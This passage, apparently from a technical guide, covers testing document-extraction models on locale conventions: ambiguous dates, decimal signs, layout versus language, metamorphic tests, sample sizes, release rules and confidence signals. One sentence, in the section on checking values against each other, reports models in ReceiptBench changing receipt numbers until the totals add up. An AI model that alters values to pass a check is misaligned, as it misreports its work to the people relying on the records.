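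One hotel bill lists charges of $79.33 and a "Total Balance Due" of $0.00, because the guest has already paid. When asked for the total, Qwen3-VL-4B returned 0.00 before training and 79.33 afterwards. Before training, the model also gave the guest's home town, Carlsbad, as the place of the stay, although the hotel's address in Ridgecrest was at the top of the page.

### Separating language from layout

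Every example in MDU comes from a different document, so its German and English pages differ in subject, type and image quality as well as language. The results therefore don't show that German layouts are harder to read than English ones. Law accounts for 4.9% of the English examples and 35.9% of the Italian ones. When Gabburo and colleagues gave each language the same mix of subjects, the language gap barely changed, which rules out subject as the main cause but not type or image quality.

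Document type may matter as much as language. After the researchers adjusted for task and language, the easiest and hardest subjects were 5.9 points apart, slightly more than the gap between English and German. Food, which includes menus and tables, was among the hardest. Scoring may also contribute to these gaps. In one task, the score depends on how many of the reference answer's words appear in the model's answer. *Datum der Rechnung* and *Rechnungsdatum* both mean "invoice date" but share no words, so a model could lose points for giving one when the reference uses the other.

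Scan quality can have a much larger effect than any of these. When Barzelay and colleagues reduced the resolution of their images from 200 to 50 dots per inch, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.8% to 65.7% and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 96.6% to 56.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points. If a company's German branch faxes its invoices and its British branch emails them as PDFs, a difference in scores between the branches could come entirely from image quality.

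Comparisons within one language can have the same problem. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) compares registration forms that average 1.83 pages with contracts that average 5.87, and acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of layout from that of length.

A tester can separate the effects of language and layout by making four versions of the same invoice, one for each combination of two languages and two national layouts. In an invented example, ordinary American invoices score 94% and ordinary Italian ones 84%. A test with only those two versions could not show whether language or layout caused the difference.

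| Version | If layout matters more | If language matters more |
|---|---|---|
| English text, American layout | 94% | 94% |
| English text, Italian layout | 86% | 92% |
| Italian text, American layout | 92% | 86% |
| Italian text, Italian layout | 84% | 84% |

The layout effect is the average difference between the two layouts within each language. In the first column, it is ½ × [(94 − 86) + (92 − 84)] = 8 points, and the language effect is 2 points. In the second column, the layout effect is 2 points and the language effect is 8. If the two differences in the brackets differ greatly, the effect of the layout depends on the language, and the average does not show this.

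All four versions need the same image quality. Their dates and amounts must have only one possible reading, so that a month swapped with a day doesn't count as a layout error. Each country needs several templates, so that one badly designed invoice doesn't represent all Italian invoices. The mixed versions are realistic, since an Italian supplier may well keep its usual layout when it writes to foreign customers in English.

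It is unclear whether anyone has tested a model on the same text in two national layouts, but some studies have varied only the layout or only the language. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) changed only the width and margins of pages that contained questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 52.6%. Even a layout change unrelated to national conventions can therefore move a score by 2.5 points. *M3DR* (2025) translated documents into 22 languages and kept the visual elements of the originals, but its purpose was to train and test document search.

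### Layout cases to include in a test

MDU covers only languages in the Latin script, and ReceiptBench has no Arabic or Hebrew documents, so testers need their own test cases for right-to-left and vertical text.

| Case | What the document contains | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax held back | The Milan consultant's invoice | Net total 1000, gross total 1220 and amount due 1020 euros |
| Bill already paid | Charges of $79.33 and a balance due of $0.00 | Total 79.33, amount due 0 |
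| Blank cell | The headings *Imponibile*, *Sconto*, *IVA* and *Totale*, with no discount | Discount empty, VAT 220, total 1220 |
| Three dates | German invoice with supply on 18 March, issue on 25 March and an arrival stamp of 27 March 2026 | Issue date 25 March 2026 |
| Two prices | Japanese receipt with 1,000 yen before tax and 1,100 yen with tax | 1000 and 1100 yen in separate fields |
| Right-to-left table | Arabic invoice with item numbers at the far right and line totals at the far left | Totals from the leftmost column |
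| Vertical text | Japanese certificate with the application date and issue date in neighbouring columns | Each date in its own field |
| Seal over text | Japanese invoice with a seal over the end of the company name, which appears in full elsewhere | The full name |
| Column order | Company accounts with the previous year's column first | The current year's figure |
| Two addresses | Bill from a hotel in Ridgecrest to a guest in Carlsbad | Place of stay Ridgecrest |

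## Building and scoring a cross-locale test

The cases listed so far can show that a pipeline misreads a value. To estimate how often it does so in a particular country, a tester needs many cases from that country, a correct answer for each, and a pass mark chosen before anyone sees the results.

### Choosing locales and conventions

The test should cover every country the organisation receives documents from now and every country where it plans to expand. Volume alone should not decide how many cases each country gets. A hospital that receives 20,000 creatinine results a year in mg/dL and 50 in µmol/L should test both thoroughly, because a single misread result can change a patient's dose. For LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues targeted countries with at least a million native speakers of the language. That threshold suits a general study, but a fish importer that used it would leave out its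 suppliers in Iceland.

CLDR, the database of locale conventions used for the table of number formats, is a good source for the usual ways of writing values. Version 49 came out on 22 October 2026 and covers 100 languages well enough for a complete user interface, according to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026).

Contributors vote on the values in CLDR. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Process* says they should be speakers of the language who live in the country. A value needs at least eight votes for approval in established locales and four in others, where one reviewer from a participating organisation can be enough because they have four votes. The Consortium doesn't guarantee that approved values are free of errors.

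Because not every writer follows the usual convention, at least two people who handle such documents in the country should also check the conventions and the cases independently. They won't always agree. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three professional annotators judged what kind of knowledge each of 500 test questions required, 100 in each of five languages. All three gave different answers on 23 questions, 13 of them in Lithuanian. If two Italian bookkeepers read the same date differently with the whole invoice in front of them, the correct result may be to abstain.

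The tester should record which CLDR version the test uses. Version 49 changed the preferred clock in Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zambia to 24 hours. Version 50 will switch the default week numbering to the ISO system. A program that takes week numbers from CLDR could then move the start of an American supplier's week 15 of 2027 from 4 April to 12 April in the answer key, although the supplier still counts weeks as before.

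### Checking relations between outputs

When nobody knows the right output for an input, a tester may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Metamorphic testing checks that relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, use the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard on a large network. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the program has an error if it returns different distances.

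In symbols, a metamorphic relation has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system, x₁ and x₂ are its inputs, R_in is the relation between the inputs, and R_out is the relation between the outputs. Two relations are especially useful for testing conventions: the same meaning written in another format must give the same value, and an ambiguous string must give a different value when the stated locale changes.

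| Relation | First input | Second input | Required outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, another format | 03/04/2026 on a Milan invoice | 04/03/2026 on a Chicago invoice | Equal: 3 April for both |
| Same meaning, another format | 1.234 kg on a delivery note from Madrid | 1,234 kg on one from Mexico City | Equal: 1234 kg for both |
| Same string, another locale | 03/04/2026 with "Country: Italy" | 03/04/2026 with "Country: United States" | Different: 3 April and 4 March |
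| Same string, another locale | 1.234 kg with "Country: Spain" | 1.234 kg with "Country: Mexico" | Different: 1234 kg and 1.234 kg |

The second relation doesn't apply to strings such as 04/04/2026, which mean the same thing in both countries.

A pipeline can satisfy either relation and still be wrong. One that always reads the month first turns both 03/04/2026 from Milan and 3.4.2026 from Berlin into 4 March. The values are equal, so the first relation holds, although both should be 3 April. The tester can avoid this by pairing a day-first country with a month-first one. A pipeline that returned 4 March for Italy and 3 April for the United States would satisfy the second relation with two wrong answers. Whenever the tester knows the correct value, as with invented documents, the test should also check the output against it.

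Relations are most useful for real documents that nobody has labelled. Suppose a company has 1,000 unlabelled invoices from Italian suppliers. The tester can run each one with and without a note that the supplier writes dates day first. If the two runs give different dates, one is wrong, probably the one without the note.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them on three models that are now old (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2). The tests covered tasks such as answering questions and judging whether a text is positive. The outputs broke the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original input was wrong, so this kind of test misses many consistent errors.

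The researchers also checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and found that 62% were real. Most false alarms occurred because the program that created the second input changed it too much or too little. In one, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others occurred because software has difficulty telling whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. Tests of dates and numbers should produce fewer false alarms, because ordinary code can rewrite the value exactly and compare the normalised results character by character.

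The tool that ran these tests is open source, and *LLMORPH* (2026) describes how to add relations to it. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, advises teams to begin with five to ten relations specific to their system and to rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes. A language model can suggest relations, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that some suggestions sound plausible but are wrong. For example, a relation might require an invoice's date to stay the same when its currency changes from euros to dollars. This could be wrong if the currency sign is the only cue to the locale, because a different reading of the date could then be reasonable.

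### Running each document twice

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, applied metamorphic testing to services that accept uploaded files. They saved the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, and asked the services for a decision, such as the answer to a medical exam question or whether a credit card customer would default. The services used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. None of these were among the strongest models of late 2026. On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of cases.

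The file format may not explain all of that 41%. The researchers ran every file three times with randomness at its lowest setting, and the decisions still varied. In the worst combination of service and format, only 11% of cases got the same decision all three times. A tester who compares an Italian invoice with an American one should also run the same Italian invoice twice. If 4% of the identical pairs disagree and 12% of the Italian–American pairs do, part of the 12% is variation between runs.

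### Planning coverage with a checklist

A tester who writes cases as they come to mind will probably write many about day-month order and few about units. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid that helps avoid such gaps. Each row is an ability the system needs, and each column is a type of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

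The CheckList results show why a good overall score isn't enough. BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified 92.7% of the texts in a standard test as positive or negative, but it failed 84.8% of simple cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

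The two relations for conventions fit the last two columns of the grid.

| Ability | Known answer | Output should stay the same | Output should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-month order | 25/04/2026 is 25 April | 3 April in Italian and American formats | 03/04/2026 for Italy, then for the United States |
| Decimal sign | 12,50 is 12.5 | 1234 kg in Spanish and Mexican formats | 1.234 kg for Spain, then for Mexico |
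| Family name | KIM Min-jun has the family name Kim | Kim Min-jun and Min-jun Kim | YANG Li, then Yang LI |
| Unit | Glucose of 10 under "mmol/L" is 10 mmol/L | 10 mmol/L and 180 mg/dL, for a field in mmol/L | 30 under "mmol/L", then under "mg/dL" |

Every row should have cases in each locale where the ability matters. An empty square is then visible before release.

### Writing the cases

Paired test cases are easier to get right if the tester stores each meaning once and has ordinary code write it in every format. For their multilingual date test, Bhatia and colleagues split each date into year, month and day, then formatted it by each language's own rules. The stored date can also serve as the answer key, so nobody has to work out later what 03/04/2026 meant.

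The surrounding document should come from the locale too. A real Italian invoice, with its names and amounts replaced, is a better template than a translated American one. The tester then makes several copies of each case, with cues ranging from none to an explicit note about the format, as in the graded invoices described earlier.

Abstention should be the correct answer for some cases. To write one, the tester removes every cue that would resolve an ambiguous value, then asks native readers to confirm that they can't determine the value from the page. The output schema needs a way to mark a value as undecidable, because otherwise the pipeline can't pass these cases. They must also look like the rest of the test, because if every cropped receipt is undecidable, a model could score well by abstaining whenever an image is small.

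The test also needs a random sample of real documents from each locale, because invented ones can't reproduce everything that arrives in practice, such as a stamp over the date or an order number that looks like a date. Two people should label the real documents without seeing the pipeline's output, so that a plausible wrong value doesn't influence them. If a date is still ambiguous, the supplier or the payment record may clarify it. Results for real and invented documents should stay separate, since the invented ones contain far more ambiguous values than normal traffic.

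### How a test set can mislead

A program that generates test documents can put one country's conventions into another country's template. Graehl found Korean names in English order in training data, and a test with the same fault would make a model that misreads ordinary Korean names look accurate. Graehl also tried having a small model, Gemma-4 12B, replace names and places while it translated. The output had the right format in all five trial sentences, but two had a city where the label required a county, which automatic format checks didn't detect.

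Month names can also cause problems. In Russian, 3 April is 3 апреля, but April on its own is апрель, so a program that pastes a month name into a template can produce an ungrammatical date. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) explains that CheckList's templates, designed for English, can't handle such changes in word form. One of the Hausa formats in the test by Bhatia and colleagues combines an Islamic month with a Gregorian year. Ramadan will begin twice in 2030, in January and in December, so "3 Ramadan 2030" in that format would be ambiguous.

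The tester can detect faults like these by counting how often each convention appears in the test and in a sample of real documents. If the family name comes first in 90% of Korean names on real forms but in only 4% of those in the test, the generator is wrong.

Translated tests can keep the original country's assumptions. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) corrected a machine-translated test of AI agents in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. A Korean question about returning bottles on a road trip still involved American highways and miles. Some reference answers were also wrong. One answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, which the Arabic version had translated as "lion cub".

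After the corrections, the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the model and language. Gains that large mean that much of the apparent weakness in other languages came from the test, even though some questions may have become easier. The researchers have an interest in this result because they work for LILT, a translation company that benefits if customers conclude that machine translation needs human review. The attached files, such as PDFs and images, stayed in English, so the corrected version still doesn't test whether agents can read documents in other languages.

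Bad translation made the models in those results look worse than they were, but a translation that leaves conventions unchanged can make a model look better than it is. If someone translates the words on a Chicago invoice into Italian but leaves the date as 04/03/2026, meaning 3 April, a pipeline that always reads the month first will get the date right. The same pipeline would misread that date on a real invoice from Milan, where it means 4 March.

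The scoring program can also hide errors. Kaye's scorer accepted both the British and the American reading of a date, so it did not penalize answers that swapped the day and month. Before using a scorer, the tester should give it some deliberately wrong answers, such as 4 March for the Milan invoice, and confirm that it rejects them. The scorer should also accept harmless variations, such as 1234.00 for 1234.

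Averages can hide a failure in one locale. The Korean dates that Graehl added to the training data raised the average score over seven languages by only 1.2 to 2.1 points, less than a third of their effect on the Korean score. A fault that appeared only in Korean would likewise change the average much less than the Korean score.

### Rates to report

For each field in each locale, four figures describe how the pipeline performs:

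- The misreading rate is the share of ambiguous values with a decisive cue that the pipeline reads by the wrong convention, such as 4 March for 03/04/2026 on a Milan invoice.
- The processing error rate is the share of unambiguous values that it gets wrong, such as a damaged digit or an era year that it can't convert.
- The abstention rate is the share of values that it marks as undecidable.
- The cost-weighted error is the average cost of its wrong values and abstentions per document.

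The tester should report the abstention rate separately for values with a decisive cue and values without one. Abstaining wastes a reviewer's time when there is a decisive cue, but it is correct when there isn't, because any date the pipeline returned would be a guess. Values without cues often can't be assigned to a locale, so the tester should report those by field and language. If the pipeline returns 8 April for 03/04/2026, neither the day-first nor the month-first convention explains the result, so the tester should list it separately as a processing error.

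Abstentions count in the denominator of the misreading rate, so a pipeline that abstained on every item would have a misreading rate of zero. The misreading rate should therefore be reported alongside the abstention rate.

If every document has a decisive cue, the cost-weighted error is

C = a × (m × k + r × q) + (1 − a) × u × k

where a is the share of values that are ambiguous, m the misreading rate, r the abstention rate on ambiguous values, and u the processing error rate. A wrong value costs k and a human review costs q. The formula ignores abstentions on unambiguous values, which should be rare.

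In this invented example, 36% of dates are ambiguous, a wrong due date costs 50 euros and a review costs 2 euros.

| Due dates | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings, of 300 ambiguous dates | 24 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Abstentions, on the same 300 dates | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) |
| Processing errors, of 300 unambiguous dates | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Cost-weighted error per invoice | €1.80 | €0.33 |

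For Italy, the calculation is 0.36 × (0.08 × 50 + 0.05 × 2) + 0.64 × 0.01 × 50 = 1.80. If 5% of the company's invoices are Italian, the misreading rate across all its ambiguous dates is 0.05 × 8% = 0.4%. Reporting only this figure would make the pipeline appear to work well, although it misreads 8% of ambiguous Italian dates.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

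(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases produces no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With no errors in 300 cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

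That bound applies only to the kind of case in the test. Among 300 dates spread evenly over the year, about 108 are ambiguous. The other 192 can't show whether the pipeline confuses the day and month, so the bound on the misreading rate is 3/108, or about 2.8%. To lower it to 1%, the tester needs about 830 random dates or 299 ambiguous ones.

The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when the observed rate p is zero, because it gives an error of zero however few cases were tested. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). An exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids the problem.

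The same result can lead to different published bounds. In *Detecting a single event*, Bland (2013) uses a chance of 2.5%, the usual choice for a range with two ends, instead of 5%. The bound is then about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 cases. Suppliers should report which calculation they used.

Both bounds assume that the cases are independent. If a tester makes 300 invoices from ten templates, the thirty invoices from each template may pass or fail together. In the worst case the test amounts to ten observations, and a perfect result only shows that the rate is below 26%. Adding templates then helps more than adding dates. Running the same invoices several times doesn't add cases. It reduces only the variation between a model's answers to the same question, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes from variation due to the choice of questions.

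Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. For a pipeline, that population is the future documents from one locale. If the test invoices are cleaner than those documents, the true error rate can exceed the bound no matter how many cases the tester adds.

A rule that allows no errors will reject many good pipelines. Each row of the next table describes a test that, if passed, shows with 95% confidence that a pipeline's error rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a good pipeline, with a true error rate of 0.2%, passes.

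| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the good pipeline passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The tester has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who begins with 299 cases, finds an error and moves to the next row gives the pipeline a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Comparing two versions of the same invoice

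Suppose a tester makes an Italian and an American version of each of 200 invoices and runs both through the pipeline. The pipeline gets the date right on 84% of the Italian versions and 92% of the American ones. McNemar's test helps judge whether the difference could be chance, using only the pairs in which the pipeline got one version right and the other wrong.

| | American version right | American version wrong |
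|---|---|---|
| Italian version right | 160 | 8 |
| Italian version wrong | 24 | 8 |

If both versions were equally hard, the 32 mixed pairs would split roughly evenly, with about 16 each way. They split 24 to 8. With b = 24 and c = 8, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 32 = 8

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. An exact calculation, which is better for small numbers, gives 0.7%. The test can also compare an old and a new prompt on the same invoices.

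McNemar's test detects whether one version is harder, not whether the pipeline gives consistent results within each pair. If the mixed pairs had split 16 to 16, the statistic would be zero, although the pipeline would still have given conflicting results on 16% of the invoices. In Zhang and colleagues' test on medical questions, the service that used Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 55.4% of the time with Markdown files and 57.2% with JSON files, but its decision differed between the two formats in 16.1% of cases. The tester should therefore report the share of pairs that disagree as well as the test result.

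A tester who compares ten locales with the American version runs ten tests, and one of them may look significant by luck. The Holm correction, which Zhang and colleagues used, allows for this by comparing the smallest of the ten p-values with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on. If Italy's 0.7% were the smallest, it would exceed the first threshold of 0.5%, and the difference wouldn't count as significant. The best estimate would still be that the pipeline gets 16% of the dates on Italian invoices wrong, so a release rule should set a maximum error rate for each locale rather than depend on a significant difference between locales.

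### A sample release rule

This rule applies to due dates on invoices. The tester sets the numbers of cases before the first run, using the same calculation as the earlier table of errors allowed and cases needed.

| What the tester counts | Cases | Most allowed | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings of ambiguous dates with a decisive cue, in each locale | 473 | 1 | Rate below 1% |
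| Processing errors on unambiguous dates, in each locale | 473 | 1 | Rate below 1% |
| Guesses at dates without a cue, in each language | 93 | 1 | Rate below 5% |
| Wrong dates in real documents, in each locale | 93 | 1 | Rate below 5% |
| Abstentions on ambiguous dates with a decisive cue, in each locale | The same 473 | 47 | No bound; the limit protects reviewers' time |

A locale passes only if it meets every limit. If Italy fails, people keep reading Italian invoices while the pipeline handles invoices from the countries that passed. The tester reruns the whole test after any change to the model, prompt or parser. After a failure, the next test needs new cases, because the developers may have adjusted the prompt to suit the old ones.

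There are good reasons to set stricter limits. A 1% misreading rate on 100,000 ambiguous dates produces 1,000 wrong dates that nothing flags. The errors may also affect the same people each time, since a supplier whose invoice is misread in April will probably send a similar one in May. The 5% limit for real documents is loose, and those documents matter most.

There are also reasons for a looser rule. People misread 03/04/2026 too, and a pipeline with an error rate of 2% would be an improvement on clerks who get 4% wrong. To find out, the organisation would have to give its clerks the same test. Strict limits also delay good systems. A pipeline with a true misreading rate of 0.2% has a 76% chance of passing the first line in one locale, but only a 6% chance of passing it in all of ten locales. This is a strong argument for releasing one locale at a time. Real samples are also harder to collect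 for small countries, because a company with twelve Icelandic invoices a year can't collect 93 of them.

One way to choose the limit is by the cost of an error. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year from Italy, of which 3,600 have ambiguous dates, and will accept losses of 500 euros a year from misread dates. If each misreading costs 50 euros, the company can tolerate ten a year, or 0.28% of the ambiguous dates. The pipeline would then have to read about 1,080 ambiguous test dates without an error. If each misreading cost only one euro, the company could tolerate a rate of 14%, and about 20 test dates without an error would be enough.

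This calculation includes only the company's own losses. A benefits office that misreads a date of birth may lose nothing while the applicant loses a pension, so the office's limit has to reflect the applicant's loss.

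## Preventing and catching misreadings in operation

A pipeline that passes its release test will still misread some values in use, and the number can grow if more documents arrive from a country whose documents were rare before. Its owner can prevent some misreadings by giving the model better information, and catch others with automatic checks, human review and monitoring. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on ambiguous dates or numbers, so the case for most of them rests on how they work and on results for other kinds of error.

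### Giving the model what the organisation already knows

An accounts department usually knows where a supplier is based, even if a bad scan has cut off the address, so it can add "Supplier's country: Italy" to the prompt with little effort. The country has to be the supplier's, not the customer's, because the supplier wrote the date.

Records of this kind helped a great deal in Bangladesh. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a government system that reads land registers. Clerks wrote the village and district inconsistently on the index pages, or left them out. When the model had to read these fields, it got only 7.6% of pages completely right. The office knows which register it is scanning, so the system now takes the location from a catalogue, and 86.8% of pages are completely right. Naming the country in the prompt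 is a weaker remedy, because the model can ignore it.

A supplier's expected format is more useful than its country, since Canadians, for example, write dates in more than one order. An earlier invoice dated 27/02/2026 shows that the supplier puts the day first. If invoice dates are spread evenly over the year, five earlier invoices have a 99% chance of including at least one with a day above 12, which shows the order. Clear evidence on a new invoice should override the stored format, because suppliers change their invoicing software. For numbers, worked examples helped more than hints in the experiments described earlier.

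### Keeping the original characters

A schema with a single date field makes the model interpret and normalise the date in one step, so the record loses the date as printed. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework without experiments, Lonkar (2026) recommends keeping a string such as 1.250,00 EUR exactly as printed and storing the normalised amount separately, under a declared locale convention. Each value also gets a status, which can mark it as ambiguous, illegible or absent. The table applies this idea to the due date on a Milan invoice that also has an issue date of 25/03/2026.

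| Schema | Field | Allowed values | Filled in by | Milan invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | due_date | A date | Model | 2026-03-04 |
| After | due_date_raw | Text exactly as printed | Model | 03/04/2026 |
| After | due_date_order | day_first, month_first, year_first or unknown | Model | day_first |
| After | due_date_evidence | Text from the page or the supplier record, or empty | Model | 25/03/2026 |
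| After | due_date_model | A date, or empty | Model | 2026-04-03 |
| After | due_date_status | resolved, ambiguous, illegible or absent | Model | resolved |
| After | due_date | A date, or empty | Program | 2026-04-03 |

The order comes before the date because a model writes its output in sequence, and the larger models in CAPRI chose units better when they first inferred the user's background. Nobody appears to have tested whether this also works for dates.

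A program can check the longer record more thoroughly than a bare date. It can confirm that the evidence appears on the page and that 25/03/2026 rules out the month-first order. It can also convert the raw string using the order the model named and compare the result with the model's date. If the model names the day-first order but writes 4 March, the dates conflict and the record should go to a person. If it names the month-first order and writes 4 March, the comparison finds no conflict.

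Amounts need a raw field too. A database that stores 1.500 as a number keeps only 1.5, which looks like an ordinary price and lacks the zeros that suggested the point was a thousands separator.

### Letting a program convert

Ordinary code converts the same string the same way every time, so fixing an error once corrects every later record. But code set to the wrong locale can misread values without raising an error, just as a model can.

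The scoring code in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, can misread numbers and miss errors in dates. It treats the last point or comma in a number as a decimal mark only if one or two digits follow it, so it reads 1.234 as 1234. That suits totals in euros, but it would turn a petrol price of 1,759 euros a litre, where the comma is a decimal mark, into 1759 euros. The rule for comparing dates ignores the order of the numbers, so a date with the day and month swapped counts as correct. It would even accept 17 April 2026 for 3 April 2026, because they share a month and a year.

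A strict date converter makes a wrong setting easier to notice. A parser that switches to day first whenever the first number is too large to be a month will read 13/04/2026 without reporting an error, while one that accepts only month-first dates will stop with an error. The converter should take the date order from the record's order field and reject any date that doesn't fit.

### Checking values against each other

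Checking that the due date comes after the issue date catches some cases where the day and month have been swapped. An Italian invoice issued on 3 May 2026 with 30 days to pay falls due on 2 June. If the dates are read month first, they become 5 March and 6 February, and the check flags the error. But an invoice issued on 3 April falls due on 3 May, and the misread dates, 4 March and 5 March, are still in the right order. The results differ because May has 31 days and April has 30. Comparing the gap between the dates with the stated payment term catches both errors.

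Checking that an invoice's items add up to its total has a similar limitation. It can show that the points in the amounts mark thousands, but not if every amount has one. Items of 1.200 and 1.350 euros add up to 2.550 whether the points mark thousands or decimals.

Format and arithmetic checks added little to the other signals Jin and colleagues used to find wrong values, because most of the wrong values were well formed. The checks are still worth running because they use almost no resources, but passing them is only weak evidence that a value is right. Lonkar recommends recording each check's result separately, so that a chance match in the arithmetic doesn't hide a value that isn't on the page. A person should review any record that fails a check, because asking the model to fix it can lead the model to change the numbers until they add up, as happened with some receipts in ReceiptBench.

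### Asking, abstaining or listing the readings

When neither the page nor the supplier record shows how to read a date, the pipeline can ask someone or abstain. At the earlier example's costs of 50 euros for a wrong due date and 2 euros for a review, a person should check the date whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds 2/50, or 4%. If 5% of invoices put the day first, reading such a date as month first costs an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.50 euros, slightly more than a review.

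This calculation assumes that the reviewer can find the answer. A reviewer who sees only the cropped receipt the model saw would also have to guess, so the screen should include the supplier's earlier invoices. It should offer the choices "3 April 2026" and "4 March 2026", with the months spelled out, because 03/04/2026 is as ambiguous to the reviewer as it was to the model.

Another approach is to list every reading before choosing one. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) applies this to database questions. "Return the rating of each hotel" could mean its stars, its guest reviews or both. One language model generates an initial list of readings, a second model trained for the purpose adds the missing ones, and a third turns each reading into a database query.

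On the AmbiQT test, the method found every valid reading for 53.2% of questions, compared with 12.3% when a model wrote the queries directly. Without the second model, the figure was 26.0%, and it fell to 13.9% when the first model was asked to correct its own list, because the model deleted valid readings. On Ambrosia, a harder test, the full method found every valid reading for only 18.8% of questions. The models used, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, are now old.

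Dates are much easier than questions about hotels, because a short program can list every possible reading of 03/04/2026. The pipeline can then check whether the choice matters. If today is 10 April, an invoice with that due date is overdue whether it was due on 4 March or 3 April, and the company can pay it without asking anyone. The pipeline should still record that the date is ambiguous, since a later step may use it for something else.

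### Why a misreading can look certain

Confidence methods try to pick out the values people should review. One method uses token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text it wrote. Another runs the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. A third has another model judge the output.

The usual measure of such a method is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested several methods on 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, now an old model. Token probabilities had an AUC of 0.705, the model's own stated confidence 0.692, and agreement between five runs 0.744. A combination of 40 signals, including the quality of the scan and a second extraction with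 a different kind of prompt, reached 0.928.

Jin and colleagues also built a system that combines many signals. For Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it could approve 49–72% of fields automatically while keeping errors to at most 10% of the approved fields. With a 5% limit, the share fell to 28–68%. Both limits are looser than the 1% in the sample release rule.

These signals may all miss errors caused by a default convention. Suppose a model gives 4 March a probability of 0.97 whenever 03/04/2026 appears without cues. If 5% of such documents put the day first, the model is right 95% of the time, which is close to its score. If that share rises to 60%, accuracy falls to 40%, but the score stays at 0.97 because the input is the same. Statistical guarantees like the one Jin and colleagues use also fail here, since they assume that new documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

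*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models given ambiguous questions picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions they got wrong. Stated confidence was sometimes a better signal, because some models could detect that a question was unclear.

Repeated runs help only if the wrong answers differ. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

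C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer a occurs. C is 0 if eight wrong answers are all different and 1 if they are all the same. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models of two sizes on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on one maths test. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but those mistakes were more often the same. The problem is worse with 03/04/2026, which has only one wrong reading, so C is 1 for any model.

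*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats each time it answers a question do not become rarer in larger models, although other errors do. According to Althoubi's summary of that study, a detection method that compares the meaning of several answers to the same question had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between answers and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that stayed the same.

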